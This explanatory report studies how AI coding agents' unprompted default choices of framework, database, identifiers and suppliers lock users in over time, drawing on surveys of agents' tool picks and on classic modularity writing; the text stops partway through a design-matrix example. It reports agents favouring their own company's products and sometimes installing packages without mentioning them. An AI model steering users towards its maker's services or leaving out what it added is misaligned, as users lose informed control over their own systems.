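# How AI agents' early default choices close off users' options, and when agents should ask first

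## Early technical choices and the options they close

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself with tools, such as writing files, running commands and installing software. People who ask agents to build software tend to describe what it should do and say little about how to build it. When the instructions leave something open, the agent makes a default choice. Most of these choices are very easy to change later, but everything the user builds afterwards depends on a few of them, and those few largely determine what the user can practically do a year later.

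A small example shows both sorts. In *Nobody asked for it*, Schipper (2026) gave 23 AI models a prompt that begins, "Build a small REST API in TypeScript for storing bookmarks." (A REST API is a program that other programs use by sending requests to its web addresses, and TypeScript is a programming language.) Each bookmark has a URL, a title and optional tags. The service has to create, list, fetch, update and delete bookmarks, keep them after a restart, and come with tests. Schipper deliberately left everything else open. Over this task and two others, the median run took from 0.9 minutes with the fastest model to 39 minutes with the slowest. When an agent asked a question, Schipper always told it to choose whatever it thought best and build it. Many real users would say the same without knowing which choices they had approved.

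They had approved four choices without examining them. The first was a framework, which is ready-made code that does the routine work of one kind of program, here receiving web requests and sending answers, and determines how the programmer structures the rest. The second was where to store the bookmarks. A plain file is enough for one person. A database is a program that keeps data in order, finds it quickly and lets many people read and write at once without corrupting each other's work. The third was the type of identifier each bookmark needs so that a request to delete one reaches the right record. It can be a counting number (1, 2, 3) or a UUID, a 128-bit value that is usually random and so long that separate machines can generate them without producing duplicates in practice. The fourth was the test tool, which runs the small programs that check whether the service works.

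An interface is what one part of a system offers for other parts to use. The bookmark service's interface consists of its web addresses and the format of its responses. A dependency is anything a program needs in order to work. The service depends on its framework, and a phone app that calls the service depends on the service's interface.

On day one, all four choices take almost no work to change, because there is no data, nobody else calls the service, and an agent can rewrite the whole thing in minutes. Suppose the service does well and after a year has forty endpoints (addresses that answer requests), a few thousand users, a phone app, and a customer who has written a script that depends on it. The table gives rough estimates of how hard each choice would then be to change.

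| Change | On day one | After a year of use |
|---|---|---|
| One framework to another | Minutes; one or two files | Days or weeks; forty endpoints, plus the login and error handling around them |
| File to database | Minutes; the storage code | Days of coding, then a move of every bookmark while users keep adding more |
| Counting numbers to UUIDs | A line or two | Every table that refers to a bookmark, every address a user has saved, the phone app, the customer's script |
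| One test tool to another | Minutes; a handful of tests | Hundreds of tests to rewrite, and no user notices |

Real cases support the general pattern, though most come from far bigger systems. The clearest figures are for moves between test tools. Covey-Brandt reported in *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* that Airbnb used AI models to move nearly 3,500 test files from one tool to another in six weeks. The company had estimated that doing it by hand would take 1.5 years of engineering time. Asana, which makes project-management software, finished a similar move in two weeks for about $12,000 in model and infrastructure costs, against an estimate of $6 million. Gergely traced the $6 million to a rough calculation in *We need to talk about migrations with AI* and thinks it is probably too high. Even so, the job became much smaller.

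Early choices about identifiers have caused worse problems. Let's Encrypt issues the certificates that let browsers check a website's identity, and on 17 November 2019 it could issue none for nearly five and a half hours. Let's Encrypt's *2019.11.17 Autoincrement maxed out* (2019) traces the outage to a table that had run out of row numbers because it used an integer type that stops at about 2.1 billion. Choosing the larger type at the start would have meant changing one word. Buildkite, a company that runs automated builds and tests for software teams, had to widen the same kind of column on more than 2 billion rows. Changing it in place would have meant days to weeks of downtime. The simplest alternative was to add a second, wider column, write to both, copy the old values across and then swap the columns.

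A bookmark service will not reach two billion rows in a year, and converting the IDs in a database of ordinary size can be manageable. *Lessons I learned converting all my database IDs to UUIDs*, a post on Code with Jason, describes making the switch in a live application that held patient records. The developer hit many small snags and caused one production incident, but recovered from it without much trouble. In hindsight, he recommends working off-hours, looking very carefully for columns that refer to the old IDs, and keeping the old IDs.

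The largest example is in storage. ChatGPT still keeps much of its data in a PostgreSQL database in which a single machine takes all the writes. Zhang (2026), in *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users*, explained that splitting the existing data across machines would mean changing hundreds of endpoints and could take months or even years. OpenAI has put it off. It no longer allows new tables in that database, and new features store their data elsewhere. The original choice was reasonable, given that the database now serves 800 million people, but splitting the data would have taken almost no extra work at the start.

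An early choice can also affect how hard it is to change another one later, as when an agent's choice of identifier makes it easier or harder to switch databases. Google Cloud advises that UUIDs are generally easier to move to a new database than sequential numbers, because the old and new systems can both keep issuing them without clashes. But random UUIDs can slow a database down, so Buildkite uses sequential numbers internally and UUIDs for anything a customer sees.

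### Four kinds of reversal cost

Reversal cost is everything it takes to replace an earlier choice. There are four kinds, and telling a user "we can always rewrite it" covers only one of them.

Changing code takes more work when more places rely on the original choice. Agents have reduced this kind of work the most, as Airbnb and Asana found with their tests. Nobody outside the company has to do anything, and if the new code is wrong, the company still has the old code.

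Stored data is harder to replace than code. An agent can rewrite a program from a description, but it cannot recreate the bookmarks that a few thousand people saved over a year. Someone has to move them all correctly, usually while the service is running. According to O'Reilly's *Database As a Fortress*, a chapter of advice for software architects, a team can live with bugs in the application for a while, but bugs in the database can be disastrous. Working faster does not always help, because some changes have to be made slowly to protect the running service. OpenAI limits how fast its engineers fill in a new field on an existing table for this reason, and Zhang notes that the job can take over a week.

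Vendors, customers and regulators can also make an early choice hard to change. When GitLab, which hosts code for software teams, considered replacing its sequential ID numbers with UUIDs, GitLab's *Cells* listed as the first drawback that the change might break existing identifiers. Customers have those identifiers in links and scripts that GitLab cannot edit, and a faster agent does not make customers update their scripts any sooner. Joint work with a vendor can also discourage a change. OpenAI is working with Microsoft's Azure database team on a feature that will let its PostgreSQL system grow further, and much of that work would no longer be useful to OpenAI if it moved to another database. If the owner of the bookmark service has told a regulator which country the users' data is stored in, moving the data means new paperwork and perhaps a new review.

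The fourth kind is people's knowledge. Those who run a system learn where it is slow, which errors are harmless and why it has its quirks, and replacing the system makes some of that knowledge useless. When an agent built the system, some of the knowledge may never have existed. *Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with a small demonstration, argues that agents pick the framework, database, login system and hosting together, in seconds, and leave no record of why. Anyone who wants to undo such a choice first has to work out what it was for and whether anything relies on it.

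### When an option counts as foreclosed

An agent's choice forecloses an option only when the user did not see the choice, would have cared about it, and can no longer easily change it. The definition is narrow because every choice rules something out, and it would be useless to object to all of them.

Sequential numbers in public web addresses can meet all of these conditions. The user asked for a bookmark service, got one that worked, and never noticed that its addresses ended in 1, 2 and 3. Anyone who creates a bookmark can now estimate how many the service holds. That hardly matters for a private tool, but it may matter a good deal if the user later sells the service to businesses, and by then other people's scripts will depend on the addresses.

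Suppose the agent had proposed storing the data in a plain file, had explained that this suits a single machine but would be awkward to outgrow, and the user had agreed. Moving to a database a year later would take just as much work, but the user would have knowingly accepted that work in exchange for the convenience. OpenAI's engineers are in that position today, since they know what splitting their database would take and have decided to wait.

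An internal name, such as that of a table, doesn't meet the condition that the user would have cared. After a year, backup scripts and reports all use the name and changing it would be a nuisance, but no user will ever ask for that. The test tool, finally, doesn't meet the condition that the choice would take a lot of work to change. The user may well not have seen the choice and may have had a preference, perhaps because a colleague knows a different tool. But once Airbnb's engineers had built their conversion process, it handled 75% of the files in four hours, so converting a few hundred tests should not take long.

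Whether the user "would have cared" is hard to judge in hindsight, because everyone cares about a choice that went wrong. A fairer test is whether the user would have wanted a say at the time, if told in a sentence or two about the alternatives and what a later change would cost. The agent often lacks the facts to judge this. An essay that O'Reilly published on AI and software architecture gives examples of facts that no training data contains, such as that the operations team is three people or that the finance chief has just frozen spending on cloud services. What counts as "cheaply" also depends on the user. Asana's $12,000 is a minor expense for a company whose engineers cost about $300,000 a year each, but it is more than most hobby projects will ever earn.

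### Fowler's irreversibility and Bezos's doors

Programmers were arguing about hard-to-change early choices long before AI agents made any. The best-known statement is "Who Needs an Architect?", a 2003 essay by Martin Fowler, who writes on software design. *Fowler on Architecture* (Brodwall, 2003) quotes its central passage. Fowler starts from the computer scientist Ralph Johnson's remark that a system's architecture consists of the decisions you wish you could get right early. He explains that people want to get these decisions right early because they perceive them as hard to change. He adds that programmers can make any single aspect of software easy to change, unlike a building's basement, but don't know how to make every aspect easy to change at once.

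Fowler took the term "irreversibility" from the economist Enrico Zaninotto, who told a software conference in 2002 that it was one of the main sources of complexity. In a passage reproduced in Column2's *Irreversibility breeds complexity* (2006), Fowler concludes that one of an architect's most important tasks is to get rid of architecture by finding ways to make decisions reversible. He gives the example of a database administrator who made it easy to change a project's database layout and move the data along with it, so the layout was no longer an architectural matter. Similarly, an agent can ask the user about a choice that is hard to reverse, or it can spend a little effort making the choice easy to undo, which leaves less to ask about. It cannot do this for every choice, a limit Fowler also acknowledges. Users are also poorly placed to demand reversibility because, as Fowler later wrote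 in *Software Architecture Guide*, they don't immediately perceive architecture.

Jeff Bezos addressed the same problem in management. In Amazon's letter to shareholders for 2015, he divided decisions into one-way doors (Type 1) and two-way doors (Type 2). Someone who walks through a one-way door and dislikes what is there "can't get back", so these decisions call for slow deliberation and consultation. Most decisions are two-way doors, and individuals or small groups should make them quickly. Bezos worried that large companies use the slow procedure for everything and stop inventing. In the following year's letter, he went further in favoring speed, arguing that people should make most decisions with about 70% of the information they would like to have.

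An agent that builds a whole service in four minutes makes the opposite mistake by treating every decision as a two-way door. Bezos mentioned this mistake only in a footnote to the first letter, where he called it "less interesting" and acknowledged some survivorship bias. He wrote that companies that habitually use the light procedure for Type 1 decisions go extinct before they get large. That risk matters more to someone who has just handed a young project to an agent.

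A choice can also become harder to reverse over time, which the door metaphor misses. On the first afternoon, all four choices in the bookmark service are two-way doors. The identifiers become harder to change when the first customer saves a link, and the storage when the first real data arrives, while the test tool may always be easy to replace. Since nearly every choice is reversible on day one, the agent has to consider how reversible each will be once people rely on it.

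### Costly choices and destructive acts

Early technical choices differ from destructive acts, such as deleting a user's files or wiping a database. Destructive acts remove something that already exists, and the loss is immediate and, without a backup, permanent. They are also fairly easy to spot in advance because the command itself is dangerous, so a tool can simply require confirmation before any deletion.

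The usual protections against destructive actions miss bad design choices, because these choices destroy nothing when they are made. The command that installs a framework the user will regret looks just like the command that installs one that will suit them for ten years. Someone can nearly always reverse the choice later, but each new endpoint, record and customer adds to the time and money this takes. A backup of the bookmark service, for example, will restore every bookmark after an accident, but it will also restore the same sequential ID numbers.

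Reversing an early technical choice can take a lot of work and also involve deleting data. Moving a year of bookmarks from a file to a database, for example, is slow and needs care, and it usually ends with deleting the old file.

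## How coding agents choose frameworks and databases

In a small web project, someone types "i need a database, what should i use" to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code recommends PostgreSQL and Drizzle, a library the program uses to read and write its data. In the same reply, it installs Drizzle, writes a first layout for the data and sets up the connection. This example comes from a survey by Ong and Vikati (2026), *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, in which replies took 88 seconds on average.

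A coding agent makes several decisions when it answers a user's single question. According to *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026), each time engineers consider a dependency, they have to decide whether to use outside code at all, which package and version to use, and whether something already in the project would do.

Konrad and colleagues surveyed six coding tools and described five mechanisms by which agents make technical decisions without discussing them. The first is the choice of model, since different models structure code differently and few people think of choosing a model as a technical decision. The second is how the agent divides up its work, because handing separate files to separate sub-agents also sets the boundaries between the system's parts. The third is default configuration, since an agent falls back on its training unless the developer writes rules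 for it. The fourth is templates, which come with a framework, a database, a login system and hosting. The fifth is integration protocols, which are standard ways of connecting a program to outside services and shape how the finished system communicates with them.

The wording of the request also matters. Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three prompts. The first asked for a bot that answers product questions from a list, and it produced 141 lines of code in two files, with the questions in a plain data file. The second also required answers in a fixed format, with a check that each answer fitted it, and the program grew to 472 lines in four files. The third gave the bot three tools: searching a knowledge base, looking up an account and passing the customer to a human. That version had 827 lines in six files and was the only one with a database (SQLite).

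Konrad and colleagues call this an illustration, "not experimental proof", and they ran each prompt only once. The prompts also ask for different amounts of work, so the programs would be expected to differ in length. The database is more interesting, because someone who writes that a chatbot can look up accounts is thinking about what it does for customers and may not realise that the sentence also introduces a database.

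### Habits from training

Models learn to program from existing code, and they tend to use the tools that were common in it. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency in models that were given no project files. The researchers asked eight models, 100 times each, to write the initial code for five kinds of project. For a database project, seven of the models used the library SQLAlchemy every time, and the eighth used it 99 times. For a web server, 88% of responses used Flask, a framework from 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, a newer framework that was gaining popularity much faster.

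Twist and colleagues then described five projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a trading platform that must react very quickly. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model wrote Rust, a language designed for speed and safety. When the researchers asked the same models which language would suit each project best, the top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 cases. Sometimes a model wrote Python for a project but left it off its list of recommended languages. Asking an agent what it recommends may therefore reveal little about what it will install.

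Those eight models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models also have default choices, but different ones. Ong and Vikati, who publish as Amplifying, gave Claude Code up to 100 prompts in each of four newly started projects, and no prompt named a tool. They used three Anthropic models, ran everything three times and reset the project after each prompt, collecting 2,430 responses in total. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked a database access library in the web project, it chose Prisma, an established one, 79% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 always chose Drizzle, a newer rival. For background jobs in Python, Sonnet 4.5 always picked the long-established Celery, while Opus 4.6 never did.

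Ong and Vikati think that more recent training data explains the shift. The evidence for this is thin, partly because each of these percentages is based on at most 15 responses in one project. Claude Opus 4.5, from the same generation as Sonnet 4.5, also already preferred Drizzle by 60% to 40%, so the models must differ in more than the age of their data. Whatever the cause, an update to the agent can change which library a user's next project depends on, even if the user asks for the same thing.

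Schipper's tests in autumn 2026 show the same kind of habit in models from many more companies. Each of the 266 runs started in an empty directory without Schipper's own settings. Schipper compared pairs of runs on each choice, such as the framework or the test tool, and found that each line of models had a recognisable style. If models simply followed common practice, two runs of one model would agree no more often than runs of two different models.

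Most of them shared some habits. In 69 of the 83 runs that built the bookmark service, the agent added a creation date that the prompt had not asked for. Two of the newest GPT models kept to the data the prompt described. The extra field may well help the user. If the service never records when people save their bookmarks, those dates cannot be recovered a year later, so leaving the field out would close off more options than adding it. Adding it has the smaller drawback that other programs may come to rely on the field once it appears in the service's responses.

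### What the project already contains

Agents have much less to decide when they join an established project. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) covers 26,760 pull requests (proposed code changes) that five agents wrote for fairly popular public projects. The agents imported a library in 29.5% of them but added a new dependency in only 1.3%, mostly for testing and other developer tools. Unrequested frameworks and databases are therefore mainly a problem in new projects.

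Even in a new project, the first choice influences the next ones. In Ong and Vikati's survey, PostgreSQL made up 90% of Claude Code's database picks in a web application built on the framework Next.js and 77% in a Python project. In a third project that ran entirely in the browser, Claude Code usually chose Supabase, which combines a database with login and file storage. For hosting, it chose Vercel in every Next.js response and Railway in 82% of the Python ones. These adjustments are sensible, but they make the framework a bigger decision than it looks, because a user who accepts Next.js will probably also get hosting from Vercel, the company that develops it.

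This dependence on context makes the survey's framework results hard to interpret. Claude Code used the Express framework in all three of Konrad and colleagues' chatbots, but Express never appears among the recommendations that Ong and Vikati recorded, even as an alternative. Ong and Vikati's projects already had their main technology in place and, as they acknowledge, some of the picks are tautological, such as FastAPI for a project that already uses FastAPI. Their database figures are more informative because the projects did not yet have a database.

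### Web search

An agent can also look for a suitable tool online. Armature's *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (2026) compared Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex and with Cursor, another widely used coding agent. Armature had agents build 75 realistic projects with invented company names and histories, removed parts such as payments or file storage, and then asked the three agents to add the missing feature. The requests imitated four kinds of user, from a beginner who describes only a symptom to an engineer at a large company with rules about suppliers. Armature ran 16,893 sessions and published the 5,292 that it considered valid and ready.

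Codex searched the web in 94% of sessions, Cursor in two thirds and Claude Code in about 30%. Claude Code's rate rose to about 80% when the task needed a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running untrusted code. Armature attributes this to sandboxes being a newer field that the model had learned less about in training.

Searching gives an agent more recent information, but it also makes the agent's choice depend on how vendors describe their products. *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), a summary of the Armature results by the software company Pinggy, reports that agents regularly chose the email service Postmark over Mailgun after reading that Mailgun's free plan had "1-day retention". That limit is a good reason for some users to avoid Mailgun, but it is irrelevant to others. PayPal is well known and came up in 139 sessions, but the agents never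 chose it.

### Templates and instruction files

A template's author makes many choices for every user before the agent starts work. Some products have defaults so consistent that they work much like templates. Konrad and colleagues note that Bolt.new, Lovable and v0, which generate whole apps from a description, all default to TypeScript, to React for building the page and to Tailwind for its appearance. A developer who knows one app built with these defaults can quickly understand another, but a security flaw in any of the shared tools affects a great many apps at once.

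Users can steer the agent with an instruction file, a text file in the project that the agent reads before each task. They might use it to require PostgreSQL or forbid new libraries. In *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, Lulla and Zhang (2026) found no controlled experiment on whether such instructions reliably change an agent's choice between an existing library and custom code. They therefore registered a plan for one. They will give Claude Code and Codex five programming projects, each in five stages. Some runs will have no instruction file, some will have a file that favours existing libraries, and some will have a file that favours custom code. They will also test whether a ban works better than a stated preference.

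Their plan includes a check on whether the agents report the packages they add. An agent that builds a login system may install a password library without mentioning it in its reply, and a user who doesn't read the code might learn of it only from a later security audit. An instruction file is also of limited use to someone who doesn't know which choices are coming, since it takes some experience to write "ask me before adding a database" in advance.

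### Building in-house, and whether the agent may ask

Sometimes the agent installs nothing and writes the feature itself. Custom code came up repeatedly in 12 of Ong and Vikati's 20 categories, but was the clear favourite in only two categories. It accounted for 252 of the 2,073 responses with a clear main pick, or 12%. Claude Code wrote its own feature flags, which are switches that turn part of a program on or off, in 69% of feature-flag picks. It wrote its own login system in 48% of login picks, including every one for the Python project.

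Armature noticed that this tendency partly depends on whether the agent can ask questions. When it told agents at the start to build a feature without asking anything, they leaned towards writing everything in-house. Armature thinks this is because they had no way to get permission to use a particular outside service. This is plausible, because an outside service often requires an account and a secret key, and sometimes a credit card, which the agent has to get from the user. It can write custom code without any of them.

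Armature therefore changed the procedure so that the agent first studied the project and recommended a solution. Another AI model, playing the user, then accepted the top recommendation or told the agent to choose the best option and build it. After this change, the agents relied less on the market leaders and on the cloud platform's services. For file storage, they began to choose Cloudflare's R2 in some sessions where agents had previously always used Amazon's S3.

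The simulated user never turned down a recommendation and supplied no preferences, so the chance to get approval may have been enough to change what the agents built. But Armature describes this as something it noticed while designing the test and gives no figures for it. The new procedure also made the agent compare solutions before building, which could explain part of the difference. Either way, telling an agent "just build it, don't ask me anything" can affect the result, leaving the user with a handwritten login system when they would gladly have approved an existing service.

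Ong and Vikati's agents had nobody to ask for permission, yet they chose the payment company Stripe in 91% of picks, so a lack of permission cannot explain every choice. In one example, Claude Code wrote the connection to Stripe and left a placeholder for the user's secret key. The six exceptions were mock payment screens, since a small project can't realistically process card payments by itself. Feature flags are easier to build without an outside service because a simple version needs little more than a settings file.

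The survey's percentages also leave out many cases in which Claude Code was more careful. Of the 357 responses without a clear pick, 204 contained a clarifying question or a request for permission, and Ong and Vikati could not count these towards any tool.

Estimates of how often Claude Code writes its own solution vary. Pinggy gives Armature's figure as 19%, compared with roughly 10% for Codex and Cursor. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, found 33% for Claude Code and 28% for Codex. But Ong asked about a different set of features and counted an answer as custom whenever the agent wrote actual code, even if it also discussed outside tools.

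### How far the agents agree

For some needs, the two largest surveys found the same strong favourites.

| Need | Ong and Vikati (Claude Code) | Armature (three agents, figures from Pinggy) |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 9 in 10 |
| Database | PostgreSQL, 58% | Neon, 66% |
| File storage | Amazon S3, 32% | Amazon S3, 45% |
| Hosting for Next.js projects | Vercel, 100% | Vercel, up to 100% |

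The database results differ less than they appear to in the table. Neon is a hosting service for PostgreSQL, so Armature counted suppliers, while Ong and Vikati mostly counted the underlying software. Supabase also runs on PostgreSQL, and counting its picks as PostgreSQL raises Ong and Vikati's total from 73 to 103 of 125, or 82%. A strong preference for PostgreSQL restricts users less than an equally strong preference for one supplier would, because several companies host PostgreSQL and anyone can run it themselves.

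Agents often disagree in ways that the overall favourites don't show. The three agents in Armature's comparison all chose the same tool in only 42% of cells, which Pinggy takes to mean cases where they had the same task. For voice features, Claude Code picked Twilio, Codex picked OpenAI's Realtime API and Cursor picked Vapi. Ong gave Claude Code and Codex the same prompts in five projects, and their most frequent picks matched in 7 of 12 categories. The shared favourite was custom code in six of those categories and Grafana, for collecting logs, in the seventh.

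The same agent can also choose different tools when given the same prompt again. When Ong and Vikati repeated a prompt three times with the same model and project, they got the same tool all three times in 73% of cases. Database recommendations were among the more stable, but for caching (keeping copies of data for quick access), all three runs produced the same tool in only 47% of cases.

### Agents and their makers' products

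In this comparison, each agent recommended its own company's product more often than the other agent did. Ong deliberately included two categories in which an AI company owns one of the competing products. Anthropic had bought Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, and OpenAI had bought Statsig, a service for feature flags and experiments. Anthropic's Claude Code recommended Bun in 63% of responses, against 13% for OpenAI's Codex. Codex recommended Statsig in 27% of responses, while Claude Code mentioned it in 28% but never made it the main pick. Ong warns that this does not show deliberate steering, because documentation or training data could produce the same gap. The Bun comparison also uses only 30 responses per agent.

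A model's preference for one supplier can also be unrelated to which company owns the model. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) uses the Gini index to measure how seven models distributed their choices among suppliers. The index is 0 when every supplier gets an equal share and approaches 1 when one supplier gets nearly everything. For speech recognition, the average was 0.91. If nearly every model chooses Google for a task, a Google model making the same choice isn't evidence of bias toward its owner.

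In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 programming scenarios in which several suppliers offer comparable services, such as storing files or passing messages between programs. For each model, they calculated how often it chose services from its own company or a close partner. They then subtracted how often baseline models chose those same services, using models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI because these companies have no competing service. If a Google model chose Google in 60% of its answers and the baseline models did so in 40%, the bias would be 20 percentage points.

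Catal and colleagues found that six of the ten models with a company connection showed a statistically significant bias towards that company's products when they simply answered a prompt. The largest bias was 18.8 points. All seven models tested as agents, which built a ten-file project, favoured their own company's products, by up to 39.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that has since had several successors, had the largest bias in both cases. When it wrote all ten files in a single answer, without agent tools, Google's share of its choices fell from 79.0% to 43.2%, so knowing the full list of files in advance does not explain the agent's stronger preference. The equivalent share for GPT-5.4 Mini barely changed. Listing the alternatives in the prompt did not reliably remove the bias.

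An agent's first choice also becomes part of the project that it reads later. In runs where Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google for the first file, Google's share in four later files with unrelated tasks was 90.3%. To test whether the first file influenced later choices, Catal and colleagues gave three models a first file that already used a particular supplier. The models mostly used the same supplier in later files, and did so more often when that supplier was the model's own developer. In a real project, the user may notice the first choice of supplier but not the several later choices that followed from it.

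More recent products can build the preference into the service itself. According to Amplifying (2026), OpenAI's agent Dots builds apps on OpenAI's own platform by default rather than on outside services. This may be very convenient for someone who wants a working app that afternoon, but it also means that OpenAI both supplies the agent and runs the finished app.

### What a strong default proves

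Popular tools have advantages. Twist and colleagues point out that widely used, well-maintained libraries often lead to more reliable code, and that common languages make a program easier to read and to combine with others. People who know popular tools are also easier to find. An agent may make fewer mistakes with a tool that appeared in thousands of projects in its training data, so a slightly worse tool could give the user a better result. For a small shop that wants to take card payments, Stripe may be an excellent choice in most cases.

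An agent would also choose Stripe nine times out of ten if Stripe were merely the most common name in its training data, and Ong and Vikati say they cannot separate this explanation from quality. Other results suggest that quality is not the only influence. Claude's preferred database library changed from one model to another on the same projects, and the models that Twist and colleagues tested often didn't follow their own recommendations. Amplifying also found that asking the same questions in English and Chinese led to different tools. A question's language can hint at where the user lives, which matters for services that are hard to use in some countries, but it shouldn't matter much for a library that works the same everywhere.

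But disagreement does not prove that the agents choose badly. If Prisma and Drizzle are about equally good for a small web application, it makes little difference which one an agent picks. Catal and colleagues' finding is the hardest of these to dismiss, because the baseline models given the same tasks chose the favoured company less often. Even they did not measure whether the resulting programs were worse or harder to change.

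The people who ran these surveys have interests of their own. Armature discloses that it sells growth services to makers of developer tools and that the study is part of its work on getting products picked. It also sells software that shows companies how agents use their products, according to Armature's *Product analytics for agent sessions*. Armature benefits if vendors believe their survival depends on agents, so it has a reason to emphasise dramatic results, and it chose which third of its sessions to publish. But it released the full records of those sessions, so others can check them. Amplifying also writes partly for vendors and advises those whose tools agents don't pick. Schipper published on a personal site that advertises professional services, and a colleague ran two of the models on their own account. Catal and colleagues received funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation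 and a Swiss software-engineering association. Twist and colleagues, three of whom work at GitHub or the telecoms company BT, received public research funding.

None of these studies followed projects long enough to show whether their owners regretted the agent's choice. They measure what agents pick, and a tool that suits most projects can still be wrong for a particular one. In Ong and Vikati's survey, requests for background jobs were among the most likely to end without a clear pick. In one case, Claude Code replied with questions about how many jobs to expect and whether they had to survive a restart, which it could not have learned from Celery's popularity.

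## How one choice comes to constrain the rest of a system

An agent that picks PostgreSQL for the bookmark service can put the database code in one file or spread it over forty. The service works equally well either way on the first day. If the owner wants a different database a year later, someone has to rewrite one file in the first case and forty in the second. The work needed to reverse a choice therefore depends on both the choice itself and how the agent arranges the program around it.

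### Hiding the decisions that are likely to change

Programmers have had a good rule for this since the early 1970s. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing up a small program that indexes a text. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, so that "cheap red wine" also gives "red wine cheap" and "wine cheap red". It then prints all the versions in alphabetical order, which lets a reader look up a line by any of its words.

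Parnas thought most programmers would divide the program by following a flowchart. One part reads the lines into memory, one makes the shifted versions, one sorts them, one prints them, and a fifth runs the other four in order. All the parts that handle text work directly on the lines as stored in memory, with four characters packed into each unit of storage.

Parnas preferred a design with an extra part that only stores lines. The other parts access the lines only by calling functions, such as one that returns the third character of the second word of line 10. These functions return the same result whether the lines are packed, unpacked or on a disk. Parnas called this principle information hiding.

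The designs differ when someone changes a decision, and Parnas listed five that people might well want to change. A new input format affects one part in either design. Moving the lines out of memory or packing the characters differently means changing every part of the flowchart design, but only the line-storage part of the information-hiding design. The original program kept a list of where each shifted line starts, to avoid storing the line again. Storing full copies instead would affect the shifting, sorting and printing parts of the flowchart design, but only the shifting part of the information-hiding design. The fifth change, sorting a little at a time instead of all at once, causes trouble in the flowchart design because the printing part relies on a finished list.

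A module is a part of a system whose internals can change without requiring changes elsewhere, as long as its interface stays the same. By that definition, almost none of the five parts in the flowchart design are modules. Parnas advised first listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then designing each module to hide one of them from the other modules.

Nobody can see the difference between the two designs by running the program. Parnas pointed out that they could even produce identical running programs, because they differ only in how the programmers divide the work. Similarly, a user can test an agent's bookmark service and find that everything works without learning how hard the database will be to replace.

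Parnas thought of a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram", meaning a piece of work for one person or team. In the flowchart design, the teams have to agree on detailed memory formats before anyone can start. With information hiding, they only have to agree on the names, inputs and outputs of some functions. Similarly, if an agent hands files to several sub-agents and splits the work by steps, each sub-agent needs to know how the data is stored, and that knowledge ends up in every file.

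Hiding design decisions can make a program slower. Parnas warned that this would happen to his preferred design if every request for a character became an ordinary function call, and he proposed special tools to avoid it. It is also easy to hide too little. Parnas admitted that he had made this mistake in his own example, where the interface specified an order for the shifted lines that no other part needed. This ruled out a version that produced the lines in alphabetical order straight away and needed no sorting.

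An agent could easily make the same mistake in the bookmark service. Suppose its storage functions happen to return bookmarks in order of ID number, and the phone app starts relying on that order to show the newest last. A later switch to random UUIDs would scramble the list. An agent could also write a single storage function that accepts any query in SQL, the language most databases use. All the database calls would go through one file, but the SQL would still be spread through the program, so the function would hide almost nothing about the database.

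### Design rules and splitting

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, both then at Harvard Business School, built a broader theory of modular design on ideas like these. They summarised it in a working paper, *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002). A design rule is a decision, such as the choice of an interface, that the designers of other parts must obey and can assume is stable. Modules that contain design rules are called visible, and the rest are called hidden, meaning that decisions inside them don't affect decisions in other modules.

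Designers create hidden modules by splitting. They take two parts whose decisions depend on each other, agree on an interface between them and treat it as a design rule. After that, each side can change freely behind the interface. One of the things splitting makes possible is substitution, in which a better version replaces a hidden module. (The freedom to do so has a value in money, which Clark and Baldwin also estimate.)

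In the bookmark service, an agent could separate the database from the rest of the code by defining a few functions that save a bookmark, fetch one, list those with a given tag, and delete one. The functions' names, inputs and outputs are the design rule, and the code that implements them, including all the SQL, is a hidden module.

Splitting a system into parts adds another decision that is hard to change, the choice of interface between them. Baldwin and Clark's main historical case was the IBM System/360, a family of computers from the 1960s. IBM designed connection points for its own disk drives and other equipment, and rival companies began selling equipment that plugged into them. By the time the courts had settled most of the resulting disputes in IBM's favour, those companies were well established and IBM's customers insisted on open interfaces. An interface between two files of the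 same program is much easier to change, because an agent can find and edit everything that uses it.

### The bookmark service as a matrix

A design structure matrix makes these differences easy to count. It is a square table with the same parts listed down the side and across the top. A cross means that the part in that row depends on the part in that column, so the crosses in the database's column mark every part that depends directly on the database.

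In the first version of the service, four pieces of code create, read, update and delete bookmarks. Each calls the database directly, and the phone app calls all four.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Database | – | | | | | |
| 2 Create | x | – | | | | |
| 3 Read | x | | – | | | |
| 4 Update | x | | | – | | |
| 5 Delete | x | | | | – | |
| 6 Phone app | | x | x | x | x | – |

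Replacing the database means changing four other parts. The phone app can stay as it is if the service's responses keep their format. Once the service has forty endpoints, each with its own database calls, replacing the database means changing all forty.

Here is the same service after the agent has put a storage interface in between.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
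| 1 Storage interface | – | | | | | | | |
| 2 Database | | – | | | | | | |
| 3 Storage code | x | x | – | | | | | |
| 4 Create | x | | | – | | | | |
| 5 Read | x | | | | – | | | |
| 6 Update | x | | | | | – | | |
| 7 Delete | x | | | | | | – | |
| 8 Phone app | | | | x | x | x | x | – |

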